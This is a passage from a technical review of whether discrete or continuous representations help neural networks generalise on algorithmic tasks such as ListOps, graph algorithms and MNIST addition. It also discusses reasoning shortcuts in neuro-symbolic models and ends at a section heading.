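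A finite set of states also makes it possible to prove that a trained model is correct. Each new state depends only on the old state and one message, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could list every possible case and check the trained models against the algorithm. The models matched it in every case, which guarantees correct results on graphs of any size. Testing a network with continuous states on any number of graphs could not provide that guarantee.

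Continuous models can do well on some of these tasks. On an easier test with 64-node graphs, a continuous method called Hint-ReLIC also scored 100% on depth-first search, and another, G-ForgetNet, scored 99.1% on Dijkstra's algorithm. On one task, finding a node's greatest distance from any other, the pointer graph network made no errors until the graphs reached 1,600 nodes.

### Recovering from a wrong symbol

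Altabaa and colleagues added self-correction, which addresses the main drawback of rounding. During training, they occasionally replaced some of the computed values with wrong ones. To do well, the model had to detect values that did not fit their definitions and recompute them.

This is possible because the definitions stay in the input. If the model has stored 16 for the product of 6 and 14, it can still read the 6 and the 14 from the input. A tree model that replaces two vectors with a merged one and then rounds it no longer has the original vectors.

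Self-correction brought no significant improvement when the repeated block had two layers. It worked only with four, perhaps because the network has to find and repair old errors before it can continue. It was not always necessary, since the best of several runs of the two-layer model without it solved 99.98% of the problems on the test set for large inputs.

A model can also write a wrong symbol because it chooses too early. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) studied masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. Normally the model first fills in the positions it is most confident about. This can be a mistake when it adds two long numbers, because a carry may come from many columns away. For a column containing 5 and 1, the model may write 6 before it has worked out that a carry from the right makes it 7.

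One small model made such mistakes in 0.8% of additions in which a carry had to pass through at least 28 columns. When it chose a wrong digit, typically 82% of the columns between that digit and the start of the carry were still blank. When Kim and No made it fill in the digits from right to left, it made no such mistakes. A much larger language model of the same kind, LLaDA-8B, got 8.5% of 200 such additions wrong in its usual order and none from right to left. The models could compute each digit once they had the one to its right, but they went wrong when they chose a digit without that information. Letting the model blank out and refill doubtful digits did not reliably repair the errors.

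### When discrete values are not enough

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained their network without labels for the steps, but only on breadth-first search. It never reached a perfect validation score. In the best models, a network with k states mostly used them to number the nodes by distance from the start. This works up to distance k and then fails because no states are left. Breadth-first search itself needs only two node states and two link states. The failed models' states were all discrete, but the rule connecting them did not extend to larger graphs.

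The chain-of-thought models of Altabaa and colleagues also pass on their intermediate results as symbols, because they write each value as a token and read it again later. They still performed worse than the repeated block with continuous states. Some of them copied the equations correctly but then made arithmetic mistakes.

Kim and No found an even more severe failure on ListOps, using an eight-layer Transformer that writes down the value of every operation. For the sum modulo 10 of [MAX [MIN 2 5] 7] and [MIN 3 8], the correct output is 2, 7, 3, 0, which lists each inner result before the result that depends on it. They trained the model on 200,000 expressions of depths 1 to 5 and counted an output as correct only if every value was right.

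| Share of outputs entirely correct | Most confident position first | Inner operations first |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Depth 6 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Depth 7 | 0.013 | 0.017 |

The table shows the version with standard training, the best of three at depth 6. The model has discrete values and a label for each, but it fails on two-thirds of the expressions with one extra level of nesting. Working from the inside out does not help, so choosing too early cannot be the main cause.

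Accumulated errors cannot explain the fall in accuracy from 0.996 at depth 5 to 0.330 at depth 6 either. If errors were independent and each value were as likely to be wrong at depth 6 as at depth 5, the deeper expressions would need about 280 times as many operations to produce that fall. The individual steps must therefore have become much less accurate. Rounding protects a step from small errors in its inputs, but it cannot make the step work in situations that training did not cover.

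One possible reason is that the model has to work out which operation each position of the output belongs to. The third value might belong to an inner MIN in one expression and to the outermost operation in another, and deeper nesting creates arrangements that were not in the training data. The model also learned a separate vector for each absolute position, an approach that often transfers badly to longer sequences. In the networks of Friede and Niepert and of Altabaa and colleagues, each value stays with the symbol it belongs to, so this problem hardly arises. Kim and No did not test this explanation. Their figures are not directly comparable with Friede and Niepert's 86.9% at depth 10, which counts only final answers and leaves out the modular sum.

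*Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2025) avoids the separate list of values by having the network rewrite the expression itself. A module called the Selector finds a part that contains only plain values, such as [MIN 4 7] in [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]. The Solver computes its value, 4, and the Combiner replaces the part with that value, which leaves [MAX 2 9 4 0]. The process repeats until a single value remains. The order of the replacements does not affect the final value, so a faster version of the system selects several parts at once.

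All three modules are neural networks that learn from data, but the loop connecting them is fixed. The Solver's task stays the same at every depth, because it only receives one operation with plain arguments at a time. Petruzzellis and colleagues report that the system generalises to more complex formulas in logic, list operations, arithmetic and algebra. It clearly outperformed GPT-4o and matched or outperformed o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. It also outperformed the Neural Data Router, the continuous network of Csordás and colleagues. Unlike the Solver, the Selector and the Combiner still have to process the whole formula, so they receive inputs longer than any in training.

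## Continuous models that generalise on the same tasks

Friede and Niepert's continuous network updates every symbol's vector in every round and has no built-in mechanism for keeping a finished result unchanged until a later operation uses it. Csordás and colleagues added such a mechanism to a Transformer, which they called the Neural Data Router. It uses real-valued vectors throughout and is trained only on final answers, yet it gets 99% of ListOps expressions right at depths not included in its training data.

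### A Transformer that can wait

A Transformer keeps one vector per symbol. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network transforms the result. Csordás and colleagues treat a layer as one step of a computation. Their model uses the same weights in every layer and needs at least as many layers as the deepest expression has levels.

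The first addition is a copy gate. For each position the layer computes a new vector u and a gate g, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

new state = g · u + (1 − g) · old state

When g is 0, the position keeps its state exactly. The gate depends on what attention has just brought in, so the position of a MAX operator can keep its state until its arguments have been computed. The gate's bias starts at −3, which puts g near 0.05, so an untrained network mostly copies each position's state forward.

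The other addition, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Position i computes a probability p_ij that position j is what it is looking for, and gives j the weight

a_ij = p_ij · Π (1 − p_ik), with the product over all positions k nearer to i than j is

If two positions each match with probability 0.9 and no others match, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.09. A learned term also lets each position give more weight to positions on its left or right, which Csordás and colleagues found crucial.

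They traced the attention through a modular sum whose items include the lists [MED [MIN 1 7 4 [MAX 2 4 0 8 9]] 7] and [MED 8 5 8]. At step 1 the network copies the 9 to the position of MAX, and at step 2 it copies an 8 to the second MED, which is in a separate branch. The result of MAX becomes an argument of MIN at step 3. The result of MIN, 1, appears at step 6, and at step 7 the network collects the 1 and the 7 for the first MED.

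The table shows percentage accuracy on problems deeper or longer than those in training. In table lookup, the network applies a chain of arbitrary functions to one of eight symbols, with up to five functions in training and nine or ten in the test. The input lists the functions either in the order they are applied or in reverse. The arithmetic task nests additions and multiplications modulo 10. Arithmetic and ListOps both use depths up to five in training and depths seven and eight in the test.

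| Model | Lookup, in order | Lookup, reversed | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 22 | 74 | 71 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100 | 100 | 82 | 57 |
| Transformer | 13 | 12 | 47 | 74 |
| Transformer, relative positions | 23 | 13 | 77 | 79 |
| Transformer, copy gate, absolute and relative positions | 98 | 98 | 80 | 90 |
| Geometric attention without the gate | 16 | 15 | – | – |
| Neural Data Router | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |

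The Transformer baselines for table lookup share weights between layers, so weight sharing alone is not enough to generalise. Adding the gate to geometric attention raises accuracy from about 15% to 100%. ListOps has no equally clean ablation, but the gated versions also do best there.

The Neural Data Router's result shows that a network can generalise to deeper ListOps expressions without discrete values. Friede and Niepert's discrete model scored about 93% at depth 8 when it had to infer the graph. The Neural Data Router isn't given a graph either, and its test expressions are harder because they include the modular sum and require computation at every level. However, it had a million training examples, while Friede and Niepert's model had 100,000.

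The Neural Data Router does much worse on long expressions. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained it on a million expressions of at most 50 symbols, nested up to 6 levels deep, and reported the best of three runs. It scored 96.7% on expressions nested 8 to 10 levels deep and 22.1% on those with 900 to 1,000 symbols. Those long expressions nest up to 20 levels deep, so the network's 24 layers may have been too few. In the example above, it took seven steps to reach the third level, and at that pace 20 levels would take almost 50. But with 48 layers it scored 19.7%, so having too few layers cannot be the whole explanation.

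### Perfect scores with discrete states

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on arithmetic, Boolean formulas and ListOps at every depth from 3 to 30, after training on depths 1 and 2. The longest test expression has 41,389 symbols. The ListOps network has only 4,416 parameters, in a single layer that it applies repeatedly.

Each pass of the network solves the innermost lists. In (MAX 2 (MIN 4 7) 0), the network counts how many brackets are open at each position, which is one outside the MIN list and two inside it, and works only where the count is highest. Attention adds up the vectors for MIN, 4 and 7 at the position of MIN. A small feedforward network turns that sum into a 4, and the layer sets the vectors in the rest of the inner list to zero. A gate copies everything outside the list, so the next pass works on (MAX 2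 4 0). The network stops when no brackets are left.

This Transformer's result counts as evidence for discrete models rather than continuous ones. At the end of every pass, the model thresholds its vectors to zeros and ones, so that each remaining position holds exactly one symbol. It also rounds the weights for counting brackets to −1, 0 or 1 and the weights that route information to 0 or 1.

The intermediate passes have no labels, although the number of passes in training equals the depth of the expression. But the training set nearly supplies such labels, because it includes every depth-1 expression, and each is a complete example of a single step. Operators take two or three arguments, so ListOps has 4 × (100 + 1,000) = 4,400 of these expressions. The network mainly has to learn from the depth-2 expressions which brackets to work on first.

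One run in ten failed to converge on each task, ListOps and Boolean formulas. Every run that converged solved all the test problems, 100 at each depth. Ito and colleagues prove that a version with hand-set weights correctly evaluates Boolean formulas of any depth. When they trained with the Gumbel-softmax instead of straight-through estimators, the models no longer reliably reached the exact solution.

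The continuous baselines did badly. A Transformer that repeats one layer and uses ordinary attention scored 37–43% on ListOps at depth 3 and at most 12% at depth 10, where guessing gives 10%. CRvNN fell from 67.4% to 16.9% over the same range. Neither baseline counts brackets to decide where to work, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of rounding the states. For each way of encoding positions, only one in five runs of the repeated-layer Transformer learned even the ListOps training depths within the set number of epochs.

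Counting brackets is possible because they are in the input. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that without brackets the network would have to infer the structure, which it is not designed to do.

### Merging in a fixed order

The log-depth recurrent unit of Pert and colleagues is continuous throughout and trains on final labels only. It merges the first vector with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then merges the results in the same way until one vector remains. For two neighbours a and b, a feedforward network computes gates g_a and g_b, and the merged vector is, leaving out the bias terms,

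a ⊙ b = W (V_a(g_a · a) + V_b(g_b · b))

A sequence of 40 symbols takes six rounds of merging and one of 500 takes nine, so the longer sequence has only three more rounds in which errors could build up.

The order of merging does not depend on the sequence's content, so the method suits tasks where grouping does not matter. For example, a network can determine whether a string has an odd number of ones by splitting it anywhere and combining the answers for the pieces. Pert and colleagues encourage this associativity by initialising the matrices W, V_a and V_b to the identity, which makes (a ⊙ b) ⊙ c close to a ⊙ (b ⊙ c).

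After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the unit was tested on strings of 41 to 500 symbols in 21 regular-language tasks, which a machine with a finite number of states can solve. It scored 100% on 18 tasks and between 96.0% and 98.5% on the other three. An ordinary LSTM reached 100% on 15 of the 21. These networks tracked a finite set of states over hundreds of symbols using continuous vectors, even though small errors have many chances to accumulate at those lengths and a discrete model might seem the natural choice.

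ListOps was much harder. The next table shows percentage accuracy on expressions of 101 to 200 symbols. The models trained on a million expressions of at most 40 symbols, with a depth of up to 3 and up to 9 arguments.

| Model | Depth up to 3, 14 arguments | Depth up to 5, 9 arguments | Depth up to 5, 14 arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-depth recurrent unit | 65.2 | 38.8 | 41.5 |
| Balanced tree with the gated recursive cell | 67.7 | 39.2 | 41.4 |
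| LSTM | 51.4 | 36.0 | 38.9 |
| Best Transformer | 46.4 | 22.8 | 25.8 |

Raising the depth limit from 3 to 5 lowers the log-depth unit's score by 24 points, but raising the limit on arguments from 9 to 14 at the greater depth does not lower it further. Short paths through the network therefore solve the problem of length for this model, but not the problem of depth.

The likely reason is that a balanced tree splits expressions at arbitrary places. It may have to merge "9 [MIN 4" into one vector, which must then record an unfinished MIN list inside another unfinished list. A regular language has only a finite number of kinds of fragment that behave differently, but in ListOps that number grows with nesting depth. Pert and colleagues tested no discrete model on the same expressions, so the low scores are only weak evidence that continuous values are the problem.

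### The correct tree, with opposite results

The two experiments that gave a continuous network the correct structure seem to conflict. Friede and Niepert's network scored 71.0% at depth 10, while the gold-tree model of Ray Chowdhury and Caragea scored 100% at lengths of 900 to 1,000. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea also trained their model on shallower expressions, which settles part of the question.

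| | Friede and Niepert | Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, original data | The same model, shallower data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100,000 | about 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Greatest depth in training | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| Accuracy on deeper expressions | 71.0% at depth 10 | – | 99.95% at depths 8–10 |
| Accuracy at length 900–1,000 | – | 100% | 99.8% |
| How a node gets its value | adds messages to its state in every round | one gated merge at a time | one gated merge at a time |

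Training depth doesn't explain the gap between the 100% and the 71.0%. The two figures do measure different things. On the original data, the long test expressions nest no deeper than the training expressions, so the 100% shows length generalisation, while the 71.0% shows a failure of depth generalisation. But after training only to depth 6, the gold-tree model was still almost perfect at depths 8 to 10 and 99.8% accurate on the long expressions, which nest up to 20 levels deep. The amount of data was the same, so it doesn't explain the gap either. Neither does the choice of operators, because Friede and Niepert left out the modular sum, which should have made their task easier.

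The number of steps alone cannot explain why Friede and Niepert's network failed after ten rounds. Any binary tree over 900 symbols has a path of at least ten merges, and the path in a nested expression is usually much longer.

The tree model computes each merge once and leaves the resulting vector unchanged until the next merge uses it. The graph network can compute an innermost MIN in the first round, but at depth 10 it then updates that operator's state nine more times. Each update adds to the state, so the state keeps growing and the operator's original vector makes up a smaller and smaller share of it.

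The gated recursive cell avoids this growth. From the two vectors it merges, it computes a candidate u and three gates z, h and c, and outputs

merged = LayerNorm(z · left + h · right + c · u)

The gates can discard information that is no longer needed, and layer normalisation returns the vector to a standard scale after every merge. Rounding gives Friede and Niepert's discrete model a similar reset, which may explain part of its advantage over the continuous version.

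The most likely cause is therefore the way a node updates its value, but the data do not show which part of the update matters. It could be the gates, the normalisation, the single merge per node, or combining arguments in pairs, whereas the graph network adds all their messages together. Like the graph network, the Neural Data Router can update every position at every step, but it has gates and normalisation, and it generalises to greater depths. Adding both to Friede and Niepert's continuous network, with the correct graph, would directly test whether they matter. Until someone runs that test, the 71.0% is evidence about one continuous network, not about continuous values in general.

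A good cell is not enough either. In the comparison by Pert and colleagues, balanced trees with the same gated recursive cell scored about 40% when depth rose from 3 to 5.

### How far data can replace design

CRvNN had 16.9% accuracy at depth 10 in Ito and colleagues' experiment. When Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained it on expressions up to depth 6, it had 99.9% accuracy at depths 8 to 10. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the number of arguments, but the 83-point gap suggests that this continuous model must be trained on several levels of nesting to generalise to deeper expressions.

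Pert and colleagues examined what the training data have to cover when the task is recognising balanced brackets nested up to six deep. They put two strings in the same class if swapping one for the other never changes the answer, then counted how often each pair of classes occurs side by side. Many pairs hardly ever occur in sequences of 10 to 40 symbols but are common in sequences of about 500. When they extended training from 40 symbols to 60, the log-depth unit's accuracy on longer sequences rose from 98.5% to 100%. Better coverage of the pairs can explain this improvement, but practice with more rounds of merging cannot, because sequences of 40 and 60 symbols both take six rounds.

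More examples of the same kind help less. The Transformer baseline of Csordás and colleagues, trained on a million ListOps expressions, got 98% right at the training depths but only 74% at depths 7 and 8. In the tests by Pert and colleagues, every model lost accuracy beyond the training lengths, even with a million examples. All these networks are small, and none of the experiments varies model size alone, so they don't show what a much larger plain network could do with the same data.

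### Learned behaviour that is nearly discrete

A continuous model can come close to making discrete choices. If every gate and match probability in the Neural Data Router were 0 or 1, each position would either update or keep its current vector, and would read from a single neighbour. The network would then have a discrete structure that nobody imposed, although its vectors could still take any value.

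This kind of saturation is valuable on deep and long inputs. A gate at 0.05 keeps 95% of a stored value at each step, but only 36% after 20 steps, while a gate at 0.001 still keeps 98%. Attention has a similar leak. If each of 50 nearer positions has a 1% chance of matching by mistake, the correct position keeps about 61% of its weight. With 900 such positions, it keeps about 0.01%. Leaks of this size would go unnoticed on training inputs of 50 symbols but ruin the computation on inputs of 1,000, which may be one reason the Neural Data Router fails on long expressions.

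Published evidence suggests that some continuous models learn to behave in a nearly discrete way. Csordás and colleagues show gates that stay closed until a position's inputs are ready, but only for selected examples. Pert and colleagues found that, on regular languages, the log-depth unit's vectors form clusters that match the classes of equivalent strings, so the vectors also look nearly discrete.

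A simple first test is to measure how many gates and attention weights lie close to 0 or 1 over a whole test set. A stronger test is to round them all to 0 or 1 in a trained network and measure accuracy again. To test the values, one could replace every vector that represents, say, an intermediate result of 4 with the average of all such vectors. If accuracy holds, it did not depend on the differences between those vectors. One could also change a vector slightly and check whether the next few steps undo the change, which would show that the network has learned to correct small errors much as rounding does. A network that passed all these tests would be computing with symbols after ordinary gradient training, without the special estimators and schedules that Friede and Niepert's model required.

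## MNIST addition and the reliability of learned symbols

ListOps expressions already consist of symbols, so a network doesn't have to learn to recognise digits. In MNIST addition the digits are images, and the network has to learn symbols for them with only their sums as labels. The task therefore tests whether a learned symbol means what a person would take it to mean.

### Adding with a known rule

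*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2018) introduced the task and a system that solves it. DeepProbLog extends a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The program for MNIST addition has one rule: two images add up to Z if the first shows a digit a, the second shows a digit b, and Z is a + b. A convolutional network (CNN), the standard type for images, supplies the facts about which digit each image shows. It processes each image separately and gives each of the ten digits a probability.

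Several pairs of digits can produce the same sum, so the probability of a sum is a total over those pairs:

P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), over all a and b with a + b = s

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first image probabilities of 0.7 for 3, 0.2 for 5 and 0.1 for 8. It gives the second 0.6 for 5, 0.3 for 3 and 0.1 for 0. Three digit pairs contribute to the probability that the sum is 8.

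| Pair | First image | Second image | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The probability that the sum is 8 is 0.49, and training on the label 8 increases it. The derivative of this probability with respect to p₁(3) is p₂(5), or 0.6. For p₁(5) it is 0.3, for p₁(8) it is 0.1, and for p₁(7) it is zero because the network gives the second image no chance of being a 1. Training on this label therefore pushes the network most strongly towards reading the first image as a 3. Other training pairs combine 3s with different digits, and a misreading that gives the correct sum in one pair usually gives the wrong sum in another.

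DeepProbLog adds up all the choices exactly, so it needs neither sampling nor a relaxation. This takes little computation for two digits, which have only 100 combinations. Larger programs take longer because the system must first compile the logic into a circuit of additions and multiplications. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the system, reports that compilation took an average of 0.01 seconds for a single-digit sum and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game.

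### Where the nine-point lead comes from

Friede and Niepert compared three models on the standard task. Unlike DeepProbLog, their own model also has to learn to add.

| Model | Addition | What represents one image | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN baseline | learned | nothing separate | 89.14 ± 1.22 |
| DeepProbLog | supplied | probabilities for ten digits | 98.17 ± 0.20 |
| Friede and Niepert | learned | one of 19 categories | 98.10 ± 0.15 |

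Addition is easy for the discrete model to learn here. Adding two digits takes a table with only 100 entries, and 30,000 training pairs contain each entry about 300 times. Most of the remaining errors probably come from misread digits. A network that reads 99.1% of digits correctly gets both digits right in about 98.2% of pairs.

The baseline, which receives the two images joined together, comes from the first DeepProbLog paper. Manhaeve and colleagues also tried a version that applies the same convolutional layers to each image separately. It learned faster and was more accurate than the first baseline, but less accurate than DeepProbLog. In the 2019 paper, a baseline with parallel convolutional layers for the two images reached 93.46% against DeepProbLog's 97.20%, a gap of less than four points. The two papers' training runs differ in other ways, but processing the images separately seems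 to account for a good part of the nine-point gap, and a continuous network can do that too.

Even these improved baselines differ from the discrete model in more than being continuous, because they combine the two images in fully connected layers before they have finished recognising either. Friede and Niepert's network first turns each image into a vector of 84 numbers, then replaces that vector with the stored vector of a category. Leaving out the replacement would give a nearly perfect continuous counterpart. Friede and Niepert ran that kind of comparison on knowledge graphs but report none for MNIST addition.

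The benefit of knowing the rule is much clearer when data are scarce. These figures from *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* are percentages.

| Training pairs | CNN with parallel layers | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5 | 97.2 |
| 3,000 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| 300 | 23.6 | 67.2 |

With 300 pairs, the CNN gets about three examples of each combination of digits, while DeepProbLog gets about 60 of each digit and is given the rule for addition. DeepProbLog's results vary widely between runs at this size, with a spread of 25 points. The rule also protects against wrong labels. With 60% of the sums replaced by random numbers, DeepProbLog still reached 92.9% and the CNN 52.7%. Both advantages could come entirely from the supplied rule. Testing whether discrete digits help with little data would require training Friede and Niepert's model, which receives no rule, on 300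 pairs.

### Longer numbers

The standard test is in-distribution. Its images are new, but every pair of digits also occurs in training. For a harder test, Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on single digits and tested it on three-digit numbers. Accuracy fell somewhat because longer numbers contain more digits that the system can misread, but it still generalised well.

In the 2019 paper, a network trained on single-digit sums scored 93.4% on two-digit sums without further training, about as well as a network trained on two-digit sums (95.2%, with a spread of 1.7). Misread digits explain nearly all of the drop from its 97.2% on single-digit sums. A network that reads two images correctly 97.2% of the time should read four correctly about 94.5% of the time. This is real length generalisation, but it comes from the program, which handles place values and carrying while the network's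 task stays the same.

The CNN comparison on longer numbers shows little about continuous models. The single-digit CNN has one output for each sum from 0 to 18, so it cannot output an answer like 150. The researchers trained a separate CNN, with 199 outputs, on sums of two-digit numbers. It reached 60.9% accuracy with 15,000 examples and 1.3% with 1,500, compared with 95.2% and 87.2% for DeepProbLog. A fairer comparison would use a continuous model that writes its answer one digit at a time from right to left, passing a vector instead of a carry from each digit to the next.

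In a related experiment, the system does learn the addition step, but it receives digits as numbers instead of images. The program supplies the loop over the columns, and two small networks learn the result digit and the carry. After training on two-digit numbers, the system added 64-digit numbers without a mistake. Each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, so once the networks get all of them right and pass on an exact carry, length makes no difference. The only other system tested, differentiable Forth, also scored 100%, but it used the same kind of program.

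### Right sums from wrong digits

A model can give the right answers while its symbols mean the wrong things. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car has to stop for both, so the mistake does not show until the difference matters. A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of symbols to inputs that still produces the right answers in training.

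Full MNIST addition has no reasoning shortcuts if the model knows how to add and uses one encoder for both positions. Write r(d) for the digit the model reads when an image shows d. Some training pairs show the same digit twice, and for those the sum is right only if

r(d) + r(d) = 2d

so r(d) = d for every digit. Two separate encoders would also be safe, as long as all pairs occur. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces both encoders to read a 0 correctly, and the sums d + 0 = d and 0 + d = d then fix everything else.

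The proof fails if a single network receives both images and outputs both digits together. It could then read 3 and 5 as 8 and 0, or as any other pair with the same sum. There are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to read the hundred possible pairs of digits that keep every sum right, and only one is correct. The symbols are discrete in all of them. The design decision to process each image separately is what excludes the wrong readings.

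If the model has to learn addition as well, the training sums still force it to tell the digits apart. A model that used one symbol for both 3 and 4 would have to give both 3 and 4 as the answer to the same pair of symbols when the other digit was 0. But nothing determines which symbol goes with which digit. Friede and Niepert's model uses the same 19 symbols for digits and sums, so there are about 335 billion ways to give the ten digits different symbols. With a suitable addition step, all of them produce perfect sums.

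A small change to the task can introduce a shortcut even when the rule is known. Suppose the training label is only the last digit of the sum. A model could then misread every digit by adding 5 to it, wrapping around after 9, and still predict every label correctly. For example, it would read 3 and 4 as 8 and 9, which add up to 17, and the last digit would still be 7.

### A training set with four sums

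Missing combinations can also leave the digits undetermined. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, used a reduced version of the task called MNIST-Half, whose training data contain only four sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. The other two don't fix the readings of 2, 3 and 4, because a model that reads 2 as 3 still gets both sums right if it reads 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. With readings limited to the digits 0 to 4, three assignments fit all the training data.

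| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 1 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Each shortcut gives perfect training accuracy but the right answer for only 8 of the 25 ordered pairs of these digits. Adding a single sum, 0 + 2 = 2, to the training set rules out both, because the network must then read 2 correctly, and the readings of 3 and 4 follow.

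Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on the four sums and on larger sets. The table shows concept accuracy, the percentage of digits read correctly, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP connects a network to a logic solver. Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that are unlikely to satisfy the rules. Takemura and Inoue's own matrix method evaluates the rules as matrix operations.

| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
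|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, valid pairs listed one by one | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CNN baseline | 21.1 | 26.2 | 30.4 |

In the MNIST test set, 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the images of digits 0 to 4. We would therefore expect a score of 41.1% from a model that has learned one of the shortcuts and reads only 0 and 1 correctly. Semantic Loss's score of 19.1% matches that of a network that gives every image the same digit. Such a network has not learned a shortcut, because it gets some of the training sums wrong.

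Takemura and Inoue describe DeepProbLog as unable to escape its initial shortcut, but a shortcut would have scored about 41%, and the network scored 0.2%. A score that low means it also misreads 0 and 1, which the first two sums determine completely. Something else must have gone wrong in its training or evaluation, so this result is weak evidence about how well DeepProbLog resists shortcuts.

The middle column shows that removing the shortcuts from the data is not always enough. Once the training data include 0 + 2, only the correct reading fits, but the optimiser does not always find it. NeurASP with the general rule still scores 41.1% and the matrix method 68.3%, and both need further sums to reach 99.5%.

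The way the rules were written may also have helped some systems. In Takemura and Inoue's example for the matrix method, a label of 5 counts as satisfied only if the model reads the first image as 2 and the second as 3. Taken literally, this rule gives the model both digits and rules out shortcuts. The 41.1% on four sums suggests that training did not work that way in practice, but explicit lists could have outperformed a general rule partly because they gave the model more information.

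### When only the parity counts

Bortolotti and colleagues compared ordinary MNIST addition with a version in which the only label is whether the sum is odd or even. A model can solve this version by recognising whether each digit is odd or even, without telling a 3 from a 7. They matched each model's symbols to the digits as well as possible before measuring concept accuracy, so that a model wasn't penalised for numbering its symbols differently.

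The table gives average percentage accuracies over five runs. The concept bottleneck predicts a digit for each image, then computes the answer from these predictions. One version has an entropy term, which penalises concentrating on a few symbols. Deep Symbolic Learning stores the rule it learns as a table, and the self-explaining network also has to reconstruct the images from its symbols. All the models process the two images separately.

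| Model | Rule | Sums correct | Digits correct | Parities correct | Digits correct (parity task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | supplied | 98 | 99 | 99 | 47 |
| Concept bottleneck with entropy term | learned | 98 | 99 | 90 | 21 |
| Concept bottleneck without it | learned | 98 | 80 | 98 | 22 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 96 | 98 | 94 | 20 |
| Self-explaining network | learned | 97 | 84 | 99 | 53 |

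On the parity task, a model's answers don't show whether it reads the digits correctly. DeepProbLog answers almost every question correctly but reads fewer than half of the digits correctly, even though it is given the rule. Three of the models that learn the rule read only 20–22% of the digits correctly. A model that sorted the digits into two groups would get close to this score, since two symbols can match at most two of the ten digits.

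The left half of the table shows that ordinary sums determine the digits, except that the concept bottleneck without the entropy term gets 98% of the sums right but only 80% of the digits. The proof that rules out shortcuts assumes that the answer depends on definite symbols. It does not fully apply to a bottleneck that passes on probabilities, because these can also carry other information.

The problem isn't limited to handwritten digits. On CLEVR scenes of simple objects, with the rule supplied, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 0.99 for its answers and 0.25 for the objects' properties. (Here F1 measures the accuracy of classification, averaged over classes, and 1 is perfect.)

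A model that learns the rule along with the symbols has many more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call these wrong combinations of symbols and rule joint reasoning shortcuts. For the parity task with digits 0 to 4, they report 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model learns it. A direct count with one shared encoder gives 31 and about 55,000 for digits 0 to 3, and 179 and about 58 million for digits 0 to 4. The increase is more than a thousandfold in each case, but it overstates the variety of the mistakes, because a model that uses only two symbols needs only four entries in its table of answers, and every way of filling in the unused entries is counted as another shortcut.

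### Pairs that never occurred in training

In principle, symbols should make it easy to recombine familiar digits. A biased version of the parity task tests this. In the training pairs, both digits are even, both are odd, or an odd digit comes before an even one. In the test pairs, an even digit comes before an odd one.

One joint shortcut represents even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtracts the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but −1 instead of 1 for the test pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck on this task with different kinds of additional labels. The figures are F1 scores for the answers.

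| Additional labels | Pairs like those in training | Even digit first, odd second |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| correct answers for given digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| digits in the images | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without extra labels, the model gets nearly all of the new pairs wrong, which is much worse than guessing. Labelling every digit raises the score only to 0.40, because the labels teach the model what the symbols mean but give it no examples from which to learn the rule for an unseen combination.

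The same difficulty would arise in ordinary addition. If a model stores a separate sum for each pair of symbols and never sees 3 paired with 5, it cannot work out from the symbols that the missing sum is 8. A continuous representation that places 4 between 3 and 5 might do better, because the model could estimate the missing sum from its neighbours. The results table doesn't test this, because it has no row for a model without symbols. Its results do show that even correct discrete symbols are not enough for generalising to new combinations.

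### Mistakes that a zero hides

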